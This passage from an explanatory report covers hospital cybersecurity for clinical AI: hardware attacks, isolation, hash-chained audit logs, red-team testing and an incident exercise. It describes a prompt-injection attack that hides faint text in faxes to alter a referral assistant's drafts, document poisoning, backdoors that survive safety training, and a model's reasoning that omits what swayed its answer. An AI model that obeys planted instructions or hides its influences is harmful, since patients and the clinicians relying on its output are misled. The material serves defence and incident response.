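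Intel states in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This is consistent with what the companies had promised, but many customers buy the hardware so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, whose staff have physical access to the servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors.

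An attacker still needs physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing their interposer takes only minutes and that the rest of the attack runs in software. A dishonest technician could install it, or someone could tamper with the server during delivery.

### Software attacks and their fixes

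The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that can be carried out without visiting the data centre. In the Mior attack, someone who controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up software diverts some of the processor's security settings to a device such as a graphics card. The real settings stay blank, which lets the attacker read and change protected memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor model the researchers tested. The researchers could also make a malicious virtual machine report a harmless one's measurement.

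The Skyfall attack requires only control of the hypervisor. The researchers made a virtual machine fail to start, then read data it had left in the processor, including a disk-encryption key. They had changed the test machine to pause while using the key, though they say a real attacker could reach the same point with another technique.

AMD is fixing both flaws. It planned to send server makers the firmware for Skyfall in November 2026 and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get it from the server makers, so some servers will stay vulnerable into 2027.

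Firmware updates may not be enough to secure older processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that secret could probably forge a report that the firmware is current.

An attacker can also learn information by observing how a protected machine uses its memory, without decrypting anything. *TDXRay* (2026) demonstrates this on Intel TDX, and its researchers notified companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in November 2025. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) notice, software inside the protected machine can reduce the risk if developers follow Intel's guidance. The hospital has to ask its supplier whether the developers followed it.

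Protected memory is still worth having because it stops an administrator who simply tries to read patient data through the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues suggest also checking that the machine is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from listed processors. The invented hospital asks its supplier for such a list. It doesn't lower any threat score for having this hardware, and it would rather pay for strict limits on outbound traffic, which also protect against attackers with much less skill.

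### What isolation can't correct

Isolation restricts where a compromised model can send data and which systems it can reach, but it doesn't stop the model from giving a wrong clinical answer. An X-ray model with a backdoor could miss a collapsed lung without opening a network connection. A forged letter also passes through every layer, because nothing is wrong with the file, the connections or the software.

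### On site or in a supplier's cloud

Running the models on site would keep PHI off the suppliers' machines, and the hospital would control the hypervisor. Xu and colleagues say that privacy constraints call for secure local computation when agents work with health records. On-site systems can also keep working when the internet connection fails. Patel and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on a cloud service run by Elekta, which makes cancer treatment systems. The attack interrupted radiation treatment at several healthcare organisations, although nobody had attacked the treatment machines.

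The hospital would also take on the suppliers' work of buying graphics processors, checking model files, installing firmware and keeping spare equipment. A server room that contractors regularly enter may be easier to tamper with than a commercial data centre. Some suppliers don't let customers run their models on site.

For a 400-bed hospital with a small IT team, the cloud is probably safer for the referral assistant, because clerks can process faxes by hand during an outage. The case for moving the X-ray model on site is stronger, because the model is likely to fit on one server and a lost connection could delay an urgent diagnosis. The hospital would move it only if the supplier agreed to maintain the server.

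### When isolation cuts a needed connection

Patel and colleagues warn that abrupt isolation may interrupt monitoring or treatment, particularly during a procedure. In their simulation, making systems more important to clinical procedures raised an index of clinical impact from about 1.0 to 7.6, while exposure to attack stayed the same. Much of this increase follows from their formula, which multiplies by that importance. They are right, though, that a firewall can't tell which connections patients depend on.

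Losing some connections can be more dangerous than losing all of them. If a new firewall rule blocks the EHR but not the language model, the referral assistant could keep writing summaries without the patient's medication list. A clinician might take the missing list to mean that the patient takes no drugs. The connecting program therefore stops and sends the fax to a clerk whenever the EHR lookup fails. If the X-ray model loses its connection, radiologists see a notice on the screen that triage is down.

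The hospital first runs each new firewall rule for two weeks in a mode that logs the traffic the rule would block but lets it through. A clinician and an engineer then review the log. Systems use some connections, such as the link to the backup EHR, only when something else has failed. These connections may not appear in the log, so the team also tests the rule during the next planned EHR outage.

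## Audit logging

Isolation can limit the damage from an attack, but investigators still have to work out what the attack did. An audit log is a lasting record of events that lets them do this, perhaps months later. If an attacker manipulates the referral assistant, investigators need to know which patients were affected, which outputs were wrong, what clinicians decided based on those outputs, and when the problem started and stopped.

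An ordinary EHR log can show that the assistant's key opened a medication list at 10:42, but not what the model wrote next. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format called MedLog to fill this gap. It groups information about each model call under nine headings, from the model's version to the patient's outcome. The invented hospital uses a similar list.

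| Field | What the hospital records | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each request | When the attack began and ended |
| User | Account of the person or program making the request | Whose account an attacker may have used |
| Agent identity | The assistant's non-human identity and key | Which software acted |
| Patient | Record number | Who may need new care |
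| Model and prompt | Exact version of each | Whether an update changed the outputs |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and hash of each | Which outputs a false document could have influenced |
| Tool calls | Tool, inputs and the gateway's decision | What the assistant read or tried to read |
| Output | Draft, urgency flag and proposed orders | What was wrong |
| Clinician's action | Signature, edits, rejection or order | Which errors affected care |

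The hospital has to save the model's output, because repeating the request may give a different answer. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model answering the same questions about the same patients several times. For about one in six combinations of patient and question, the answers didn't all agree.

MedLog ran alongside four AI systems in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam, and logged between 3,406 and 2.9 million records for each. In a Swiss intensive care unit, the records exposed a fault that staff couldn't see at the bedside. A warning model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest blood test got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Similar records could help reveal a manipulated model, although none of the pilots involved an attack.

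### One record in FHIR format

FHIR has a standard format for such records, called AuditEvent. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes it as covering who did what, where, when and why. In this format an "agent" is anyone or anything that took part, so a nurse is an agent too. An "entity" is something that the agent used, created or changed, and the "source" is the system that reported the event. Here is a simplified, invented record of one request:

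```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "type": {"text": "AI request"},
  "subtype": [{"text": "Draft referral summary"}],
  "action": "E",
  "recorded": "2026-03-09T10:42:17Z",
  "outcome": {"code": {"code": "success"}},
  "patient": {"reference": "Patient/80213"},
  "agent": [
    {"who": {"reference": "Device/fax-connector"}, "requestor": true},
    {"who": {"reference": "Device/referral-assistant"}, "requestor": false}
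  ],
  "source": {"observer": {"reference": "Device/api-gateway"}},
  "entity": [
    {"description": "Model",
     "what": {"reference": "Device/summary-model/_history/7"}},
    {"description": "Standing instructions",
     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/prompt/_history/12"}},
    {"description": "Fax",
     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/fax-4471/_history/1"}},
    {"description": "Retrieved reference sheet",
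     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/chest-pain/_history/3"}},
    {"description": "Draft",
     "what": {"reference": "DocumentReference/draft-90518/_history/1"}}
  ]
}
```

The "E" stands for "execute". The ending `_history/3` identifies the third version of the reference sheet, so an investigator can open the text the model received even if someone has since corrected the sheet. When a clinician signs the draft, the EHR creates a second record with the same draft number.

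This example follows the draft of R6, the next release of FHIR. The "type" and "subtype" fields in R6 are named "category" and "code" in the current release, R5, so the hospital has to check which version its software supports.

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) publishes detailed rules for applying health data standards. Its *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* sets out how to fill in an AuditEvent when software creates, reads, updates, deletes or searches for a record. It recommends that both the program requesting data and the system supplying it log the event. If the EHR logs 5,000 reads by the assistant and the gateway logs only 4,990, then ten reads bypassed the gateway or someone deleted their log entries.

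HAPI FHIR's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP) Interceptor* describes an add-on that automates part of this work by monitoring a FHIR server and writing records in IHE's format. The add-on logs access to health records, but not a model's inputs or outputs. Noori and colleagues suggest collecting those at the API gateway, which requires no change to the model. HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026), a draft version of AuditEvent for AI systems, may lead to a more specific format.

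### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder may try to remove the evidence. A hash chain makes this detectable by linking each record to the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is record number *i*, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the hash of the previous record, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

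Suppose an intruder changes "routine" to "urgent" in the second of four records to hide what the assistant wrote. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

| Record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant retrieves a reference sheet | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Assistant marks the referral routine | a93b | 05d2 |
| 3. Clinician signs the draft | 4f60 | e817 |
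| 4. Clerk books an appointment | b2d9 | 31ac |

Editing a record in a hash-chained log changes that record's hash and every later one. A checking program, such as the one in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), recomputes the chain and reports the first record whose hash doesn't match.

However, the formula isn't secret, so an intruder who controls the whole log can replace the old hashes with recomputed ones, and the altered log will pass the check. The hospital can detect this only if it has kept the original final hash, b2d9, where the intruder can't change it. The hospital can also use this copy to detect whether someone has deleted the last few records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) suggests keeping the latest hash in storage that doesn't allow overwriting. The invented hospital copies it there every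 five minutes, using an account that the log's administrators can't access. At the assistant's average rate, an intruder could rewrite the records of about 35 requests before the next copy.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a more elaborate version for AI agents. On simulated activity, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms, and added about 48 millionths of a second per event. They acknowledge that an intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can add false records with valid hashes. The chain also can't reveal an event that never reached the log, so the comparison between the gateway's records and the EHR's is still necessary.

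### Tracing a poisoned document

Suppose the invented hospital has approved a change that lets the assistant retrieve clinics' reference sheets from the document store. At noon on 2 March, a clerk files a faxed update to the chest-pain sheet without realising it is forged. The new sheet classes chest pain during exercise as routine in patients under 50, and the assistant stops flagging some of these patients as urgent. A cardiologist notices, and staff remove the sheet at noon on 20 March. The assistant has processed 36,000 referrals in those 18 days.

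The investigators work through the log in five steps:

1. They look up the forged sheet's identifier, version and hash, and the times when staff filed and removed it.
2. They search for every request that retrieved that version, and for the same hash under other names. This finds 640 requests from 310 referrals.
3. They list the patients. There are 290, because some had more than one referral.
4. They check what clinicians did. Clinicians signed 270 drafts without changing the urgency, corrected 25 and hadn't yet opened 15.
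5. They follow the signed summaries into appointments, letters and any other AI tool that read them.

At five minutes per referral, a clinician can review all 310 in about 26 hours, starting with the patients under 50 who had chest pain. The hash finds only exact copies, so the investigators also search the store for distinctive phrases in case someone faxed the same page twice.

The fifth step is easier if investigators know which entries in the EHR came from AI. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires systems that follow it to label every record that AI has influenced. They can optionally add a record that names the model, its inputs and the person who checked the result. With the label alone, investigators could find AI-written letters but could not tell which of them drew on an affected summary.

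### The same search without the document field

If the log didn't list retrieved documents, the investigators would know only that the sheet was in the store for 18 days. Any of the 36,000 referrals could have used it. Reviewing them all would take 3,000 hours, or 75 working weeks for one person.

They could review only referrals that mention chest pain in patients under 50. If there were 900, the review would take 75 hours, but it would miss letters that use "tightness" or "angina" instead, and any other referral for which the assistant retrieved the sheet.

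They could also rebuild the document store as it was in March and repeat each retrieval. IHE similarly advises leaving search results out of the log because someone can run the search again later. That works for a medication list on a known date, but it is less reliable for an AI system's document search, because new documents or software may change which pages come up. The identifiers of a few retrieved documents take up little space, so the hospital should always log them.

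Audit logs also need to record safety-check decisions and tasks passed between agents in a separate, structured field. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searches of structured fields for these events returned only relevant records. In plain-text searches, only 1.3% of the results were relevant for safety-check decisions and 7.7% for tasks passed between agents. The events were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a hospital.

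### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The log shows that the assistant retrieved the forged sheet for 310 referrals, but the sheet may not have changed the result every time. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an investigator might look for the cause there. MedLog has an optional place for this text. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy concerns, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

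The reasoning is also text generated by the same model, and it can omit something that influenced the answer. For a 44-year-old with chest pain, it might include mild symptoms and a normal blood test but not the forged sheet.

A better test is to repeat the request with and without the sheet, keeping everything else the same. Since answers can vary by chance, the investigators run each request ten times. If the assistant marks the patient urgent once with the sheet and nine times without it, the sheet is very probably the cause. The test requires the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

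A model's stated reasoning can still give investigators a lead. If it includes an unfamiliar rule about patients under 50, they can search for that rule. But they shouldn't exclude a document because it is missing from the reasoning.

### Patient data in the log

A log of complete requests would include each fax and the patient's medication list, duplicating the most sensitive parts of about 730,000 referrals a year in one place. An intruder might find this log easier to steal than the same data in the EHR. Noori and colleagues add that detailed logs can help attackers extract a model or work out whose records it was trained on.

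The first protection is to store references instead of text, as in the example above. IHE recommends this wherever possible, because a thief who gets only the log sees record numbers instead of names and diagnoses. References can still reveal, for example, that patient 80213 was referred to a psychiatric clinic. Hashes can leak information too. Someone who suspects that a short field contains "HIV positive" can hash those words and compare the result with the one in the log. To prevent this, the hospital mixes a secret key into each hash of patient data.

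The audit log can't rely on references for drafts that clinicians reject, because those drafts never enter the EHR. The hospital encrypts them and stores them separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each record from a key for the whole batch. The investigators of the forged sheet could then receive keys for only the 640 affected requests. Anyone who obtained a batch key could read the whole batch, so the hospital must guard those keys closely.

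The hospital also restricts who can read the log. Security analysts can search the references, but the privacy officer has to approve each release of text. IHE treats reading the log as an event to be logged, which discourages staff from using the log to look up a neighbour.

### Whether privacy rules hide poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can make attacks harder to detect. A slow poisoning attack may look harmless in any single record, so finding it means comparing many patients' records. HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation put conditions on such comparisons, and the researchers say most institutions avoid large ones for fear of breaking the rules. A hospital may then need evidence of an attack before it can justify the analysis required to find that evidence.

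The argument is weaker than it first appears. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws allow hospitals to process data for their own operations or legitimate security purposes, and call the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The search for the forged sheet covers 290 patients of one hospital and is meant to correct their care. A written procedure, agreed in advance with the privacy officer, should remove most of the hesitation.

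An attack is harder to detect when it spans several hospitals. If a supplier's model has a backdoor, each hospital may see only two or three strange results, and none can freely inspect the others' records. They can share the model's version, the dates and a description of the error without naming patients. That may be enough to notice a pattern, though probably not to prove its cause.

### How long to keep records

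Privacy is a better reason to delete old logs than the cost of storage. Even at 20 kilobytes per request, the assistant would produce only about 73 gigabytes of logs a year. But a hospital that deletes all its logs after 90 days can't investigate poisoning that is discovered after 6 to 12 months. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this delay is common.

The hypothetical hospital keeps references and hashes for six years and the encrypted text for 18 months. HIPAA also requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years, although it isn't clear that this rule covers every raw log. The hospital keeps the faxes and every version of the reference sheets for at least as long as the log, because a reference to a deleted document is of little use.

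Kodathala computes each record's hash from a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. The hospital can then erase the encrypted text, log the deletion and still verify the hash chain.

Noori and colleagues also suggest saving space during routine use by keeping detailed records for only a sample of requests. That suits performance monitoring, but a 10% sample of the whole log would contain about 64 of the 640 requests that used the forged sheet. The hospital therefore logs the basic fields for every request and samples only extra detail, such as stated reasoning.

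### Gaps in suppliers' logs

The gateway can't log everything that affects an answer, because some of it happens on the supplier's side. The supplier may add its own instructions, retrieve documents from its own library or briefly switch to another model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that hospitals often have limited visibility into AI components that come through several layers of suppliers, which makes incident response harder to coordinate.

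If the forged sheet had been in a library that the supplier maintains for all its customers, the hospital's log would contain several odd answers but no document linking them. The invented hospital therefore asks the supplier to return the model version and the identifiers of any retrieved documents with each answer, so that the gateway can log them straight away. This is safer than requesting them after an attack, when the supplier may have deleted its records or have reason to withhold them. Both sides also log the same request number, so that they can match their entries even if their clocks differ.

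The supplier could still alter the rest of its log. If it sends the hospital its latest hash every day, the hospital can detect changes to earlier records, but it can't tell whether the supplier left events out from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish hashes on a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when two organisations haven't agreed on a neutral third party. A hospital and its supplier can name a timestamping service in their contract, which may be simpler and cheaper.

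AI features inside the EHR, which may bypass the gateway, are the hardest to investigate. The hospital asks the EHR supplier for a monthly export of the basic fields and for labels on everything the AI writes. If the supplier provides only the labels, investigators can find the AI's entries but not the documents they were based on. If it provides neither, the hospital would have to treat every entry from the affected period as possibly wrong, including those written by clinicians.

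## Testing the controls and responding to an attack

The hypothetical hospital considers only tested controls when deciding whether the referral assistant can launch. It also rehearses its response to an attack, because some attacks will get past controls that passed every test.

### Three kinds of test

| Test | What people do | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Specialists try to break into networks, servers and accounts | An exposed endpoint, or a key that opens too many records | A hostile fax that the system processes normally |
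| AI red-team test | Specialists try to make the model misbehave through its inputs | Planted text that changes a summary or exposes patient details | Slow or confused decisions by staff |
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an invented attack | An out-of-date phone number, or a stop button nobody may press | Technical flaws, because nobody touches the system |

For high and critical systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends an AI red-team test before launch, after each material model update and at least once a year. It also wants penetration tests of these systems to include attacks on the AI, so the two kinds of test can overlap. A hospital that relies on a supplier's report should check what the testers tried.

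Red teams also need time to adapt. Goh and colleagues cite a study of attempts to extract models' hidden instructions, in which spreading the attack over several turns of conversation raised the success rate from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models. Someone with a stolen staff account could hold such a conversation with the referral assistant, but a fax sender couldn't.

Hospitals should hold tabletop exercises at least once a year and cover each of the Council's six kinds of AI incident every two years: declining performance, deliberate manipulation, data poisoning, a privacy breach, an unauthorised action by an agent, and a supply-chain compromise.

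The US health sector held its first national tabletop exercise in July 2026, with an average of more than 500 participants over two days. They discussed a failure of login systems and outside services. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) reports strongly positive feedback. This feedback is good evidence that people found the exercise useful, but it doesn't show that their organisations would now respond faster.

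### From a threat to a pass mark

Instructions in a fax could change a summary or a proposed order. The threat model now rates the likelihood of this as 2, meaning one successful attack in ten years. A test can check whether that rating is realistic.

The team has to guess how often someone will attack, and assumes ten hostile faxes a year. At that rate, no more than 1% of them can be allowed to put an error in a patient's record. Clinicians catch some errors before signing, but the hospital's test suggested that they might miss up to 40%. The model and the software around it must therefore let through no more than 2.5% of attacks, since 40% of that 2.5% is 1% of all attacks.

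The testers fax pages about invented patients to a test number, so that each attack has to survive the conversion from image to text. An attack succeeds if the planted text changes a drug, an allergy, the urgency flag or a proposed order in the draft. The testers send each page with and without the planted text, because the model can make mistakes even when no text has been planted.

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

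$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, none successful | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if 50 attempted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be more than twice the hospital's limit. The controls therefore pass only if 120 attempts all fail.

Such a strict pass mark will often fail a good system. If the true success rate is 1%, well within the limit, the assistant has only a 30% chance of passing. With 500 attempts, the hospital could allow six successes, and the same assistant would pass about three times in four. The team has to choose the number of attempts in advance, because a pass would be little evidence of a low success rate if the team kept testing until the result looked good.

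The least reliable number here is the guess of ten hostile faxes a year. If the real number is 20, the permitted success rate halves. The calculation also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, and 120 rewordings of one idea provide far less evidence than 120 different attacks.

### AI agents as security auditors

Many hospitals have nobody who can run tests like these. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) examined whether AI agents could do part of the work. The agents audited six simple prediction models, three for diagnosing breast cancer and three for predicting death in intensive care.

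Each agent received a model, patient data and written instructions for four measurements:

- how much the model's accuracy falls when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the data
- how well an attacker can tell whose records were in the training data
- how closely the model's stated probabilities match what happened to patients
- how far a patient's data must move before the prediction flips.

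Each agent had to write its own program, combine the four results into a score out of 100 and file a report. Three agents audited each model three times, for a total of 54 runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11. GPT-4o stopped without filing a report in five of its other runs and filed an empty report in another. In the remaining run, it got the four parts of the score right but combined them into 34.84 instead of about 57. Eighteen runs cost $8 with GPT-4.1, $12 with Claude and $27 with GPT-4o. Claude needed about 25 minutes to audit all six models.

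The tests used few runs. Eniolade calculates that GPT-4o's true completion rate could be anywhere from 39% to 80%. By the formula above, even a perfect 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%.

The instructions also described each attack step by step. The agents showed that they could carry out an audit, which is useful, but someone else had decided what to audit. Newer agents may well be able to do more. The study doesn't cover prompt injection or poisoning, and none of the audited models reads text or images.

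Eniolade devised the scoring scheme, and it has not yet been independently validated. Two of the models scored perfectly for resisting altered data, but Eniolade points out that the attack may have been too weak to test them. The agents worked out their changes on a simpler stand-in model, which may not have resembled the real one closely enough. A hospital could therefore get a flawless report on a model that is still vulnerable, even if the agent did everything right.

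The invented hospital can't use this audit on its X-ray model because it has neither the model file nor the training data. It could use an agent to write varied hostile faxes for the red team and have a person check which attacks worked, but the study didn't test this approach.

### A rehearsed attack

The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) announced in its *Cybersecurity Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026) that a separate playbook on defending AI systems was due in August. In October, ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) still listed only the two earlier AI guides, so the invented hospital builds its exercise on the short response template in the HSCC guide.

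The exercise begins on a Tuesday morning. A fax lists a blood thinner that isn't in the patient's record, so a clerk calls the referring practice, as the hospital's rule requires. The practice confirms the patient takes the drug, but the assistant's draft records the drug as stopped. The missing-drug check raises no alarm because the drug's name appears in both the fax and the draft.

The Council's table of responsibilities makes two leaders accountable for several of the steps that follow, and each could wait for the other to act. The invented hospital instead names one person for most decisions, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

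| Time | Step | What staff do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Confirm | An analyst and a clinician compare the fax, the extracted text and the draft, and find a line in tiny, faint print | CISO |
| 09:30 | Stop | Pause the assistant and hold every unsigned draft | CISO or chief medical officer |
| 09:40 | Preserve evidence | Copy the faxes, drafts and logs; ask the supplier to keep the model version and its own logs | CISO, advised by the general counsel |
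| 09:50 | Revoke credentials | Cancel the assistant's keys and service account | CISO |
| 10:00 | Switch to manual work | Clerks process faxes by hand | Chief medical officer |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | Recheck patients | Clinicians review the affected referrals | Chief medical officer |
| By Wednesday | Notify | Contact patients, practices, the supplier and any authority the law requires | General counsel, advised by the privacy officer |
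| Weeks 1 and 2 | Repair | Close the route and test the fix | AI programme lead |
| Week 3 | Revalidate and return | Repeat the tests and restart in one clinic | Quality committee |

The first check takes only 20 minutes because it only has to establish whether the draft contradicts the fax. At that point nobody can tell whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary fault, but the first steps are the same for both. Nobody has evidence of a stolen key either, but cancelling the keys causes little further disruption once the assistant is off.

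### Stopping the assistant mid-task

Switching an agent off can leave a job half done. If an agent books a scan and is switched off before it checks the patient's kidneys, the scan could go ahead without the check. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore requires a way to interrupt an agent partway through a task, hold its pending actions for a person to review and save its state for investigators. Hospitals should test this at least once a year.

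The referral assistant can't place orders, so its unfinished work is less dangerous. But hundreds of drafts may be waiting for a signature when it is paused, and a clinician could sign a false one an hour later, so the pause has to lock the queue of drafts too.

The Council also wants more than one person to authorise high-impact stops. This prevents a malicious or mistaken employee from shutting down a clinical service, but it could cause a long delay at night. The assistant handles about 1.4 referrals a minute on average, so it would process more than 50 during a 40-minute search for a second person. In the invented hospital, the analyst or senior doctor on duty can pause the assistant alone for an hour. A longer pause needs the CISO or the chief medical officer, and a restart needs both. Actions should be easier to authorise when they would do less harm if mistaken.

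### When staff depend on the tool

By ten o'clock the clinics also have to process faxes without AI. At Penn Medicine's rates, clerks need about 67 hours to process a day's 2,000 faxes by hand, compared with 22 hours with AI. If the hospital can find only 44 hours of staff time a day, the backlog grows by about 680 faxes a day, reaching about 2,000 after three days and 4,800 after a week.

The clinicians could reasonably argue that a few false drafts are less dangerous than a heart patient lost in the backlog of faxes. The security team could reply that nobody knows yet how many drafts are false. On the first day, the security team has the better case because staff can see the backlog and a nurse can skim every new fax for urgent cases, whereas a false summary looks like any other.

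Once investigators know how the attack works, the assistant could restart for most referrals while clerks keep handling any fax that mentions a blood thinner. This partial restart is safe only if the investigators are right about the cause.

For the X-ray model, a partial stop might be better from the beginning. Radiologists could still start with the images it marks urgent and ignore its other labels. A false urgent label then makes other patients wait a little longer, unless there are so many false labels that they delay the images that are really urgent.

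Evidence from real outages is mostly descriptive. According to DHInsights, ransomware has forced healthcare organisations to postpone procedures, divert patients and greatly increase staff workloads. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) describes a similar disruption in November 2026, which also led the hospital to postpone elective care. These accounts don't measure harm to patients, and losing a whole network is far worse than losing one assistant. But they suggest that a hospital will need its spare staff in several places at once during an outage, so the 44 hours may be optimistic.

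ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, ranks unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event second among its health technology hazards for 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that the ranking reflects urgency, not necessarily how often a hazard causes harm. A report covered in Geller's *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (2026) recommends that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect attacks to be rare.

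In *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, Josephson (2026) advises testing fallback procedures with the people who deliver care. A discussion among managers wouldn't reveal that half the clerks joined after the assistant arrived and have never sorted a referral by hand. The invented hospital therefore turns the assistant off in one clinic for half a day every three months and times the work. If handling a fax takes three minutes instead of two, a full day's faxes need 100 hours instead of 67, and the hospital has to train more people or plan for a larger backlog.

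### From affected patients to a safe return

In the exercise, a search of the logs and the document store finds 40 faxes with the hidden line, all from three practices that use the same letter template. Somebody had tampered with the template, so the practices are victims too. The line changed 12 drafts, and clinicians signed five of them.

Those five patients get a call the same day, because one of them may have stopped taking a blood thinner. The other seven need only a new summary. Clinicians also review every recent draft that describes a blood thinner as stopped, in case the attacker used other wording elsewhere.

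The general counsel decides which authorities the hospital must notify. Suppliers must also warn the hospital when a model is compromised. The Council suggests that contracts give them at most 72 hours to do so, but the assistant would process 6,000 referrals in that time. The invented hospital asks suppliers to report any fault that could change what the model writes within 24 hours.

The repair sends a clerk any fax that contains print too small or faint to read. This blocks the method the attacker used, but another attacker could write the same line in ordinary print. The team therefore adds a check that compares each drug's status, current or stopped, in the fax and the draft.

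A backdoor in the model would need a different repair. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training methods, so more training by the supplier would be weak evidence that a backdoor was gone. The hospital would do better to return to an older version it trusts or switch to a different model.

Before a system returns to use, the Health Sector Coordinating Council requires the hospital to find and fix the root cause, then test the model on its original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. The hospital's test environment holds only invented patients, so the team runs the second test in shadow mode on the real faxes from those weeks. The team also adds many variations of the new attack to the red-team test. The assistant had passed that test before launch, but the testers had never tried anything like the hidden line,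 which changed 30% of the drafts it reached.

### What the results change

The Council describes a "closed loop" in which findings from incidents and monitoring go back into risk assessments, the AI inventory, policies and supplier management. Different findings should change different parts of the threat model.

A red-team test measures how often an attack works, so it can change a likelihood score. An exercise can't change the score because the organisers invented the attack, but it can show that a control doesn't work as the threat model assumes. For example, if staff took 50 minutes to find someone who could pause the assistant, the team would stop counting the emergency stop as a tested control until staff were faster in a second exercise.

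A real attack would also change the assumptions. Suppose the 40 hostile faxes had been real and had arrived in one year, when the team had expected ten. If 1% of hostile faxes put an error in a record, the chance of at least one error from 40 faxes is about one in three. That matches a likelihood of 3, which brings the score back to 12 and keeps the assistant switched off. To return to a likelihood of 2, the repaired assistant would have to withstand 480 attack attempts without one succeeding, instead of 120.

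The team would also add a new attacker, someone who can alter the software that referring practices use to write their letters. The threat model was based on the assumption that hostile text would usually come from a hostile sender. A list of trusted practices would not protect against this attacker, so it would no longer be safe to save time by running fewer checks on known senders.

An incident is less likely to change the risk tier. If the attack showed that clinicians rely on the drafts more heavily than the committee had thought, the marks for patient safety and clinical influence could each rise from 2 to 3. The assistant's total would then rise from 9 to 11, still two points short of critical. The tier mainly reflects what a system is allowed to do, so a successful repair shouldn't lower it either. Letting the assistant place its own orders would move it to the critical tier even if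 the hospital had never been attacked.
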